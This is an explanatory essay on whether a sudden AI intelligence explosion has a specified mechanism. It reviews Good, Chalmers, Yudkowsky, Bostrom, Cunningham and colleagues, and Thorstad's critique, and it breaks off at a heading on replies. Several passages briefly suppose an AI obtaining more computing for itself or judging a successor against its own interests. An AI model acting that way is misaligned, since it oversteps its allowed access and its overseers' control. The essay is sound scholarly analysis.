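# The intelligence explosion: is sudden AI self-improvement a mechanism or a prophecy?

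## What the singularity claim says, and what a mechanism would have to specify

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to improve itself, quickly far surpasses human intelligence, and changes human life beyond recognition. In the best-known version, the cause is a loop in which people build an AI system that is good at designing AI systems, that system designs a better one, and the better one designs its own successor sooner than people could have. For decades the idea interested mainly futurists and science fiction writers. AI companies now use their own systems to write much of the code for the next ones, and in July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, declared that the singularity had come.

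Critics have long replied that nobody has explained how the loop would get from a good AI system to an overwhelming one. That reply is hard to judge because people use "singularity" for several different claims, and an "explanation" can be anything from a suggestive picture to a set of equations.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

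Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He described the event as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he saw four ways to reach it: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might join themselves so closely to computers that the pair would count as superhuman, or biologists might raise human intelligence directly. The term was older, and Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.

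Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied terms for how Good's loop works. A seed AI is a hypothetical first system able to start improving its own design. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process that follows, in which each version makes the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tentatively traces the phrase to Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008. A seed AI only has to be skilled at AI design, which is a much lower requirement than Good's, since his machine already surpasses every human at everything intellectual.

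The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead started with measures of past progress, such as computing power, internet speed and the cost of reading genes. He found that they followed exponential curves and extended the curves to predict the date of the singularity. His case rests mostly on the regularity of the trends, and much less on what a self-improving machine would do.

### Three claims under one word

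In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky separated the claims that writers had by then mixed together.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so change today outpaces change five hundred years ago. In its bold form the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, from which forecasters can read off when a given technology will arrive.
- **The event horizon.** Minds cleverer than ours will make a world stranger than our fiction. The bold form is that nobody can predict anything about that world, since to know where a chess computer will move one would have to play at its level.
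- **The intelligence explosion.** Intelligence produces technology, and once technology produces better intelligence the circle closes. In the bold form each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a critical mass of uranium triggers more than one further fission.

The cautious forms support one another, but the bold forms conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Anyone who extends today's curves for computer hardware to 2099 is making predictions beyond the supposed horizon and assuming that superhuman engineers would work no faster than human ones.

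The mixing has continued. When Altman announced the singularity in 2026, he also described it as part of one long exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point. That description is of accelerating change, which a person could accept while doubting that an intelligence explosion will ever happen.

The dispute over mechanism concerns the intelligence explosion, because only that idea describes a process in which one machine leads to a far better one. Accelerating change depends on the historical curves, and an event horizon is a limit on what forecasters can know. From here on, "the singularity claim" means the intelligence explosion.

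### What "improving AI" consists of

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values, many billions of them in the biggest models. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program gives the network a huge amount of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and slightly adjusts the values after each batch to improve later predictions. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as solving mathematical problems or writing code. An automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the values to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

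Before a company commits its chips to a large training run, its researchers test changes such as a new network design, data mix or scoring method on smaller models. These experiments also need chips, and so does running the trained model, whether to answer customers or to do research for the company.

A developer can therefore improve AI by buying more computing, collecting better data, or finding better methods. Researchers measure progress in methods by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half the computing. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure, the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. GPT-2 is now a low target, and Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller measure would include practical abilities and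 account for how some gains depend on the model's scale.

AI systems help to find better algorithms, the better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same chips, and that model helps to find the next algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this software loop the core feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes two slower loops, in which AI systems could design better chips or help to manufacture more of them. One cycle of the software loop takes as long as training a new model, while a cycle of the chip production loop can take as long as building a factory.

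### Why a loop is not yet an explosion

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. Cunningham and colleagues complain, fairly, that people use the term inconsistently. Its definitions range from one that covers almost any technology in human history to one that covers only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. It is simplest to use RSI for both partial and full automation, as long as AI systems actually do part of the work.

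A loop of this general kind can run for decades without exploding. Engineers design chips using computers that contain earlier chips designed the same way. Yet according to research cited by Cunningham and colleagues, semiconductors are one of the industries where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

Full automation of AI research, in which AI systems do all the work that human researchers used to do, is a much stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues define a related condition, automatability, which requires only that AI systems could match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, even if companies keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. Full automation still does not entail an explosion. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but also that each doubling takes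 four times as much research as the one before, because the easy discoveries come first. With twice the workforce and four times the work, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight. After fifteen years of fully automated research, efficiency has risen sixteenfold and progress is still slowing.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this requires that, with those inputs fixed, a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the amount of new improvement per year by more than 1 per cent. The growth rate then rises over time. If the increase is exactly 1 per cent, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate, and if it is smaller, growth fades.

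If that response stayed above 1 per cent by a constant margin for ever, the equations would reach infinity on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. For example, if the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24. No physical process reaches infinity, so some assumption behind the curve has to fail first.

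The outcome depends heavily on how soon it fails. If the doublings again take twelve, six and three months, but the AI researchers then have to wait for chips to run experiments on, progress will have accelerated by itself for twenty-one months. AI systems will be eight times as efficient as before, which may be nowhere near superhuman. The chips are then a bottleneck, an input that holds progress back however plentiful the other inputs are. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of change in the strength of the loop is likely. They add that algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating while capabilities do not, for instance if capabilities had a hard ceiling.

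An intelligence explosion is a period in which the loop makes AI capabilities grow at an accelerating rate, far past human level. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, but a finite rise would be enough to make Good's claim true. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use it for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Their usage is closer to what most people are arguing about.

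### Six questions

In many sciences, explaining an outcome means describing the mechanism that produces it. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) uses examples from biology to show what such a description contains. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The activities must have an order, a rate and a duration. When a sound experiment contradicts a prediction from the supposed mechanism, researchers have to repair the account or abandon it.

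This gives six questions that make a fair test of the singularity claim. The table sets them beside the greenhouse effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses as an example of a mechanism.

| Question | The greenhouse effect | What an account of an intelligence explosion would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| What are the parts? | The sun, the Earth's surface, gases such as carbon dioxide | AI systems, human researchers, chips, data |
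| What does each part do? | Sunlight passes through the air and warms the surface; the surface gives off infrared radiation; the gases absorb it | Which research tasks the AI systems carry out, and how the results make the next system better |
| When does the process start? | When the air contains gases that absorb infrared; adding more strengthens the effect | The abilities an AI system needs before the loop can run |
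| How fast does it run? | Physicists can calculate how much extra heat a given amount of gas retains | The generation time (how long one full turn of the loop takes) and the gain per turn |
| What stops it? | The planet warms until it again sends out as much energy as it receives | Harder discoveries, bottlenecks, or a ceiling on capability, and the level at which each takes hold |
| What observation would count against it? | More greenhouse gas with no drop in outgoing radiation at the wavelengths the gas absorbs | For instance, AI systems doing more and more of the research while progress fails to speed up |

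A prophecy gives the outcome and leaves these questions open. It may still come true, but nobody can tell from it which earlier events would suggest it was failing.

Most accounts of anything difficult fall between prophecy and finished mechanism, and Machamer and colleagues have useful terms for describing them. They picture a mechanism as a chain, A → B → C, in which each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can name the activity for a step, that arrow is missing and the account is a sketch. Their main example is the way cells build proteins, by stringing amino acids together in a definite order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of the process that included the site of assembly and the source of energy, but no step that put the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA did this with holes of different shapes, each fitting a different amino acid.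 His proposal filled the gap but turned out to be wrong. The RNA in the cell's assembly sites was much alike in species whose DNA differed greatly, so it was unlikely to contain the variety of holes that different proteins would need.

So an account can fail one of the six questions and still be useful, as Zamecnik's diagram was in showing biologists what they had yet to find. Answering all six doesn't make an account true. The test separates claims that researchers can check from claims that they can only wait on, and even the writers who sound most like prophets sometimes pass part of it. Vinge, for example, properly answered the question about contrary evidence. He wrote that if brains turned out to be vastly more powerful than computers, or machine thought impossible, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly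 complex design work.

Applying this test outside biology is somewhat strained. Machamer and colleagues confined themselves to molecular biology and neurobiology and left open whether the test applies elsewhere. They also defined mechanisms as working regularly, whereas an intelligence explosion would presumably happen once. But philosophers have since settled on a looser definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it omits regularity to include processes that run only once.

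It is harder to decide how much detail a mechanism must include. Machamer and colleagues observe that every field stops explaining at a level its members find unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, stop at molecules and chemical bonds and rarely continue to quantum physics. By the same standard, an account of AI progress may stop at researchers who propose changes and test them. It need not list their discoveries in advance, and nobody expects theories of human science to do that either. Good was therefore reasonable to write, of the machines that would design later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But people can reasonably dispute whether an account may take the step "an AI system does AI research" for granted, or whether doing so leaves most of the difficulty unexplained.

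## The original argument: better machines design better machines

Good made the case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences, and later defenders have mostly tried to work out what those sentences assume. His argument can be set out in six steps. He did not write down the fourth and fifth, but his conclusion requires something like them.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
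2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That better machine is also a better designer, and the same goes for each machine after it.
6. So once people build an ultraintelligent machine, a series of ever better machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

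The first step is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and the third follows from them. The fourth also holds if people designed the first machine unaided, because the machine can design better machines than humans can, and it is itself a human design. The first problem is in the fifth step, since a machine can be better in many ways without being better at design. Even if every machine is a better designer than the last, the sixth step also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total keeps rising but never passes a fixed ceiling.

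Good spent most of his paper on how to reach the first ultraintelligent machine and very little on what it would then do. He thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he devoted several sections to how brains might store and recall meaning. His theory, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons firing together embody a thought, offered at least the beginnings of a mechanism for reaching that first machine.

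### From slightly better to far better

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that opponents would have to say which premise they rejected. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He claims that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

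To support the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method that is easy to improve, which Chalmers calls extendible, improving it will take them past human level. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

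The explosion happens in the third premise, which Chalmers supports with a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that something holds for a first case, and that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Suppose people create a system significantly more intelligent than themselves. If every such system can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same proportion, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

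The argument depends heavily on the thesis, as some arithmetic shows. If the first system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, and each later system improves on its predecessor by 10 per cent, the forty-ninth system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a human, the multiple Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence. If the gains instead run 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, every system is still more intelligent than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above human level. Both series are compatible with everything Good wrote.

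Chalmers himself says this is the most promising place to resist the argument. He answers that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive near the upper limit of possible intelligence. He also thinks small differences in ability can have large results. On his view, Alan Turing was not very different from an average human, yet he could design a computer when the average human could design nothing of importance.

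The point about evolution is reasonable, but it shows only that intelligence greater than ours is possible. Turing was working on an almost untouched problem. His success suggests that a somewhat better designer can sometimes find one very large improvement, but it leaves open whether a designer slightly better than Turing would then have found another of the same size. Few people pressed Chalmers on the proportionality thesis at the time. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he responded to a symposium of twenty-six contributions and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

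The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If three successive systems score 100, 200 and 400 on some test of intelligence, each gain is 100 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 2, 2.3 and 2.6, so the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers concedes that almost any scale on which his argument succeeds can be converted into one on which it fails. He replies that only scales matching our ordinary judgements of intelligence matter. That is reasonable for comparing a human with a mouse, but it gives little help in comparing two systems that are both far more intelligent than we are.

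He therefore offers a second version that does not rely on intelligence. It needs an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better ones. That ability must also be linked to others that people care about, such as doing science or making peace. He regards the strength of this link as an open question, though it matters less if a superb programmer that is not good at science can build a system that is.

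Chalmers qualifies all his premises with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using an ability it has. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war, another disaster, or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motives. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might prevent it, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a more intelligent successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely to stop the process.

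The condition is sensible in a philosophical argument, but it makes the forecast much weaker. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stall for lack of resources, and he admits that such a lack could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. If a bottleneck such as a chip shortage halted progress and counted as a defeater, his conclusion would still hold even though no explosion had occurred.

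### Evidence that the gains might not shrink

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the proportionality thesis as an open problem and looks for evidence about it. He calls the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A system uses its thinking ability to make minds bigger, faster or better designed, and the return is how much extra thinking ability it gains as a result.

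Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the further decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same multiplication on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each reinvestment takes as well as on how much it returns. He expects an AI to work on its own software and get hold of existing computers long before it relies on anyone building a chip factory.

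Fermi could calculate when his reactor would become self-sustaining, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can do the same for an AI's self-improvement, because nobody understands how hard it is to improve cognitive algorithms. His evidence is therefore indirect, and the most developed part comes from human evolution.

Evolution apparently did not slow down as our ancestors' brains improved, as it should have if each gain in intelligence had been much harder to achieve than the last. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. Brain size is further evidence. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a mutation that made it more efficient could have led to a smaller brain that needed less food. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky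 infers that improvements in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

Yudkowsky uses a result from population genetics to answer an obvious objection, that natural selection may have begun to act much harder on brains, so that the same gains took increasing selection pressure. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. An advantage of 3 per cent gives a chance of about 6 per cent, and an advantage of 0.03 per cent gives about 0.06 per cent. If the benefits of better brains had shrunk that far, brain evolution would have more or less stopped.

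This is decent evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about returns beyond it. Reproductive success is also a poor measure of thinking ability, and Yudkowsky accepts that competition for mates could have disproportionately rewarded slightly cleverer individuals. The human advantage may also have come largely from a one-time change, the ability to pass on knowledge through language. Yudkowsky doubts that this was the last such change, since an AI might copy skills directly between systems or rewrite its own code, neither of which humans can do.

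His argument from history starts from the fact that people have made all their technological progress with essentially the same brains. Farming, science and computers each made later inventions easier, but nobody could use them to make their own brain larger or faster. In his simplest example, human engineers thinking at a constant speed double the speed of computers every eighteen months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and computer speed would reach infinity within thirty-six months.

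Yudkowsky does not believe that figure, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He uses the example to show that a trend produced by researchers of fixed ability should not simply continue once their ability rises. This objection to extrapolating from the past seems right to me in substance, but it leaves the size of the speed-up unknown, because later chips might also be much harder to design. He also lists some discouraging history, such as the exponential growth in the number of scientific papers, even though the world has not obviously changed more in recent decades than in earlier ones. He suspects that the way research is organised wastes much of the added effort.

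Both arguments distinguish between improving a tool and improving whatever does the improving. An optimising compiler is a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. A programmer can run it on its own code to get a faster compiler, but the new compiler uses the same optimisations as the old one, so running it again achieves nothing. Evolution was limited in a related way, because after natural selection had produced *Homo erectus*, mutations still arose at random, unguided by that species' intelligence. An AI that got better at finding improvements would use the better method in its next search.

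From this Yudkowsky concludes that a system trying to improve itself without outside help should stall if it is too weak to make improvements that count, and break through into rapid improvement if it is strong enough for each improvement to help with the next. He expects only a narrow band of systems in between, making slow and steady progress towards the breakthrough. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with him at length about how sudden the rise would be and how concentrated it would be in one project.

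Like his seed AI, the system Yudkowsky has in mind here could start the loop while still well short of Good's standard. If an explosion is possible at all, an AI as good at computer science as many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working in parallel would surely be enough. Yudkowsky guesses that the process would start well below that level but well above the level of an improved compiler.

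### Effort divided by difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter written for an online reading group, defines optimisation power as the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. At first, people supply the effort. Later the system passes what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it supplies most of the effort itself.

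For example, suppose a system is past the crossover, its intelligence starts at 1, and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. Suppose also that the difficulty is such that the first doubling takes eight months.

With constant recalcitrance, each extra unit of intelligence takes the same effort. Going from 2 to 4 means gaining twice as many units as going from 1 to 2, but the system doing the work is twice as intelligent, so this also takes eight months. Going from 4 to 8 takes another eight months, so intelligence grows exponentially.

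Now suppose that recalcitrance, the effort needed to add each unit of intelligence, halves whenever intelligence doubles. Going from 2 to 4 still means adding twice as many units as going from 1 to 2, and the system is still twice as intelligent, but each unit now takes half the effort. The first doubling takes eight months, the second four, the third two and the fourth one. Even an endless series of these doublings would fit into sixteen months.

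| Months | Intelligence with constant recalcitrance | Intelligence with falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 14 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 15 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 16 | 4 | infinite |

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives the same two cases in algebra, with *I* for intelligence, *t* for time and *k* for a constant. If recalcitrance is *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is *k*/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/*k*. If intelligence starts at 1, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/*k*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *k*, here sixteen months.

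The last row of the table depends on treating improvement as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, the time taken by one full turn of the loop, rapidly approaches zero. If each turn takes at least a month, at most sixteen turns fit into the sixteen months, and their finite gains add up to a finite total.

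Bostrom has a precedent for assuming that recalcitrance falls. If a fixed team with a fixed budget doubles a system's ability at regular intervals, the same effort produces larger and larger absolute gains, so by this measure recalcitrance is falling. Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, looks like an example, though an imperfect one because the research effort behind it has kept growing. The formula also works if recalcitrance rises. If recalcitrance doubled whenever intelligence doubled, the greater effort and the greater difficulty would cancel out, and intelligence would grow linearly.

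So the formula predicts an explosion only when someone adds a claim about recalcitrance. Bostrom had several reasons for thinking it might be low around human level:

- A project might have every necessary part but one. Its system would remain feeble until somebody found the missing insight, and then jump ahead of systems that had looked stronger.
- People misjudge systems below human level. The distance between a dull person and Einstein seems enormous to us but may be small on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. A system improving steadily might look stupid for years and then cross the whole human range in a short time.
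- Once a system could read with understanding, it could quickly absorb the enormous amount of knowledge that people have already written down.
- If the software worked, its owners could run it on many more computers straight away.

I put less weight on these than on the formula's other half. The point about misjudgement explains why steady progress might surprise people, but it doesn't show that the progress would be easy. Stored knowledge and spare computers are boosts that a system can use only once. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* made this objection and added that projects had probably used up both already. Pretraining now provides much of the gain from stored knowledge before a system can do any research.

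Bostrom's case is stronger on optimisation power. A promising system attracts money and researchers, and after the crossover its own work is added to theirs. If optimisation power and recalcitrance are both constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the system supplies the optimisation power, so that it rises with the system's intelligence, growth is exponential at the same recalcitrance, even without a lucky insight or a stock of unread books. Growth faster than exponential would need recalcitrance to fall, and none of the four reasons shows that it would keep falling far above human level.

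### What the four arguments share

All four writers start from the observation that a designer can improve the ability to design intelligent systems. Their arguments also require the gains to hold up from one round to the next. Good took this for granted, Chalmers stated it as a thesis, Yudkowsky looked for evidence of it in fossils and history, and Bostrom named the difficulty of further improvement and included it in an equation. Their accounts compare as follows on the six questions that a mechanism has to answer.

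| Question | Good | Chalmers | Yudkowsky | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the parts? | A machine and its successors | A chain of systems, each made by the last | An AI's algorithms and its computers | A system and the people improving it |
| What does each part do? | Designs a better machine | Extends the method that produced it | Rewrites its algorithms, obtains more computing | Applies effort to the system |
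| When does the process start? | When a machine surpasses every human at everything | At AI+, or earlier if a lesser system can improve itself | Somewhere between a better compiler and many fast von Neumanns | It runs mainly on its own effort from the crossover |
| How fast does it run? | No rate given | Within decades, by stipulation | Seconds to years, left open | Effort divided by difficulty, with no measured values |
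| What stops it? | Nothing specified | Limits, shrinking gains, defeaters | Returns too low, or a ceiling on better code | Rising recalcitrance |
| What would count against it? | Nothing specified | Gains that shrink with each generation | Signs that evolution found each gain in intelligence much harder than the last | Recalcitrance that rises fast enough to cancel the added effort |

The second row has the least detail. Yudkowsky comes closest to filling it, but he says little about the work of rewriting an algorithm, such as choosing an idea, testing it and finding out why it failed. Good could treat all of this as one act because his machine was already better than people at everything. The later writers wanted the loop to start sooner, with a system that might be good at some of these tasks and bad at others, so it matters a great deal which ones it is good at.

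## The objection that the leap is asserted rather than explained

Some critics of the singularity claim argue that its defenders assume enormous, long-lasting growth and give little reason to expect it. Others argue that people hold the claim as a kind of prophecy, or repeat it because it is good for business.

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published online in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, is a careful statement of the first complaint. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" means something definite and that machines will come near the human level soon, although other sceptics deny one or both of these claims. He disputes only the growth that defenders expect afterwards.

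### How much growth the claim needs

Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that artificial agents will become able to raise their own general intelligence. The second is that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. The third is that this growth will lead to a break in human history, after which our fate will depend on agents far more intelligent than we are, in most versions at least a hundred times more.

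Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow to produce the leap. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even if it doubled every two years. Most defenders therefore have faster growth in mind, usually hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's model, a thousandfold increase takes a little under eighteen months.

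The growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century it grew exponentially or even hyperbolically. Thorstad recalls that a famous 1960 model extended the curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. The model described past growth well enough, but it could not show when that growth would stop.

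A chain of self-improving machines could go the same way. If the gains start at 10 per cent and halve each time, the chain never gets more than about 21 per cent above where it began. Even without a ceiling, progress can be slow. If the gains shrink more gently, as 10 per cent divided by one, two, three and so on, the total has no limit, but it takes more than six hundred machines to reach twice the starting level, compared with eight at a steady 10 per cent. In all three chains each machine can build a better one, so that ability is not enough to cause an explosion.

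### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so we should give it a low probability until somebody produces very good evidence. He doesn't think it's enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it.

Researchers disagree about how low the starting probability should be, and some disagreements in the field are almost entirely about this. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six arguments that a runaway rise in machine intelligence is possible but unlikely. Yampolskiy examined the same six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) and reached similar conclusions, but he thought such a rise was more likely than Walsh did.

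The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by doing far more research, because research productivity fell eighteenfold.

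An obvious reply is that AI researchers would be better than human ones. Thorstad accepts that they might cope better with the amount there is to know. But he thinks new ideas would still become harder to find, whoever is looking, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

Bottlenecks are the third reason. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be shortened, the whole program can never run more than ten times faster, however much the rest improves. Thorstad expects a similar limit on AI development, since some steps, such as mining materials and building chip factories, will not suddenly become thousands of times faster.

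The fourth reason is the physical difficulty of improving chips. Packing more transistors into a chip takes more energy and produces more heat, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad claims that growth will slow while engineers try to get round such limits, not that they can never succeed.

Thorstad's last reason is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing use grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in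 those fifty years, and few people would say that they had.

These reasons differ considerably in strength. The physical limits are real, but their existence doesn't show where growth would stop, and a process that stalled only after reaching a hundred times human ability would still be an explosion. The evidence about performance also depends on the scale used. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is already an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had to answer an objection about scales, and Walsh also raised it against believers, but it applies equally to sceptics.

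The 33-million figure is a better objection. Anyone who says that intelligence will multiply a thousandfold needs to explain what would multiply, and why having that much more of it would let a machine design better machines or run the world.

That leaves the falling productivity of research and the bottlenecks as the objections that matter most. Whether they would stop an explosion depends on how fast productivity falls and how severe the bottlenecks are.

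### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

After placing the burden of proof on the defenders, Thorstad asks whether the two best-known philosophical arguments meet it. Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis. On Thorstad's reading, the support for that thesis comes down to a single comparison between Turing and an average person.

Thorstad replies that the Turing example samples the curve at only one point, and the most favourable one, because in the first years of computing nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He also objects that the argument treats intelligence and skill at design as the same ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so his skill at design set him apart. The example also doesn't show a designer making a better designer, because the computers Turing designed could not design anything.

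The first of these criticisms is decisive, because one early case cannot show that the gains always persist. The second is less damaging, because Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence, as Thorstad acknowledges. But that version needs its own evidence, which the example of Turing's computers cannot provide.

Bostrom did give reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, and Thorstad examines them. Several, including stored knowledge and extra hardware, are plausible. Another is that if the first human-level AI were a computer copy of a human brain, its makers could probably simplify it and speed it up. Thorstad objects that each of these would give a burst of improvement, but Bostrom gives no reason to think the burst would continue as far as superintelligence. On stored knowledge, Thorstad notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which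 has improved our abilities only to a limited extent.

That remark is a little hasty, since no one has read more than a small fraction of the Library of Congress, and a mind that had absorbed all of it might notice things no human could. But later events mostly support Thorstad on this point, because pretraining on an enormous amount of human writing has made models much more useful without suddenly making them superintelligent.

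Thorstad argues that some of Bostrom's other reasons merely restate the hope they are meant to support. One is that a single missing insight might produce superintelligence in one leap. Another is that a system whose general reasoning became good enough could use it to improve itself very fast. Both are possible, but saying that AI systems might rapidly improve themselves once they reason well enough gives someone who doubts this no reason to believe it.

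Finally, Bostrom's curve is hyperbolic only if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, falls. His precedent was Moore's law, which he treated as regular doubling under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. If the formula includes the eighteenfold fall in research productivity, improvement has been getting harder, and the model no longer gives even exponential growth.

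Thorstad is right that the leap is asserted rather than explained in these passages. The first public draft of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, in 2022, called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits the argument better, because showing that two philosophers failed to prove a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. But Thorstad goes further elsewhere in the published version, writing that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

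### Replies on growth

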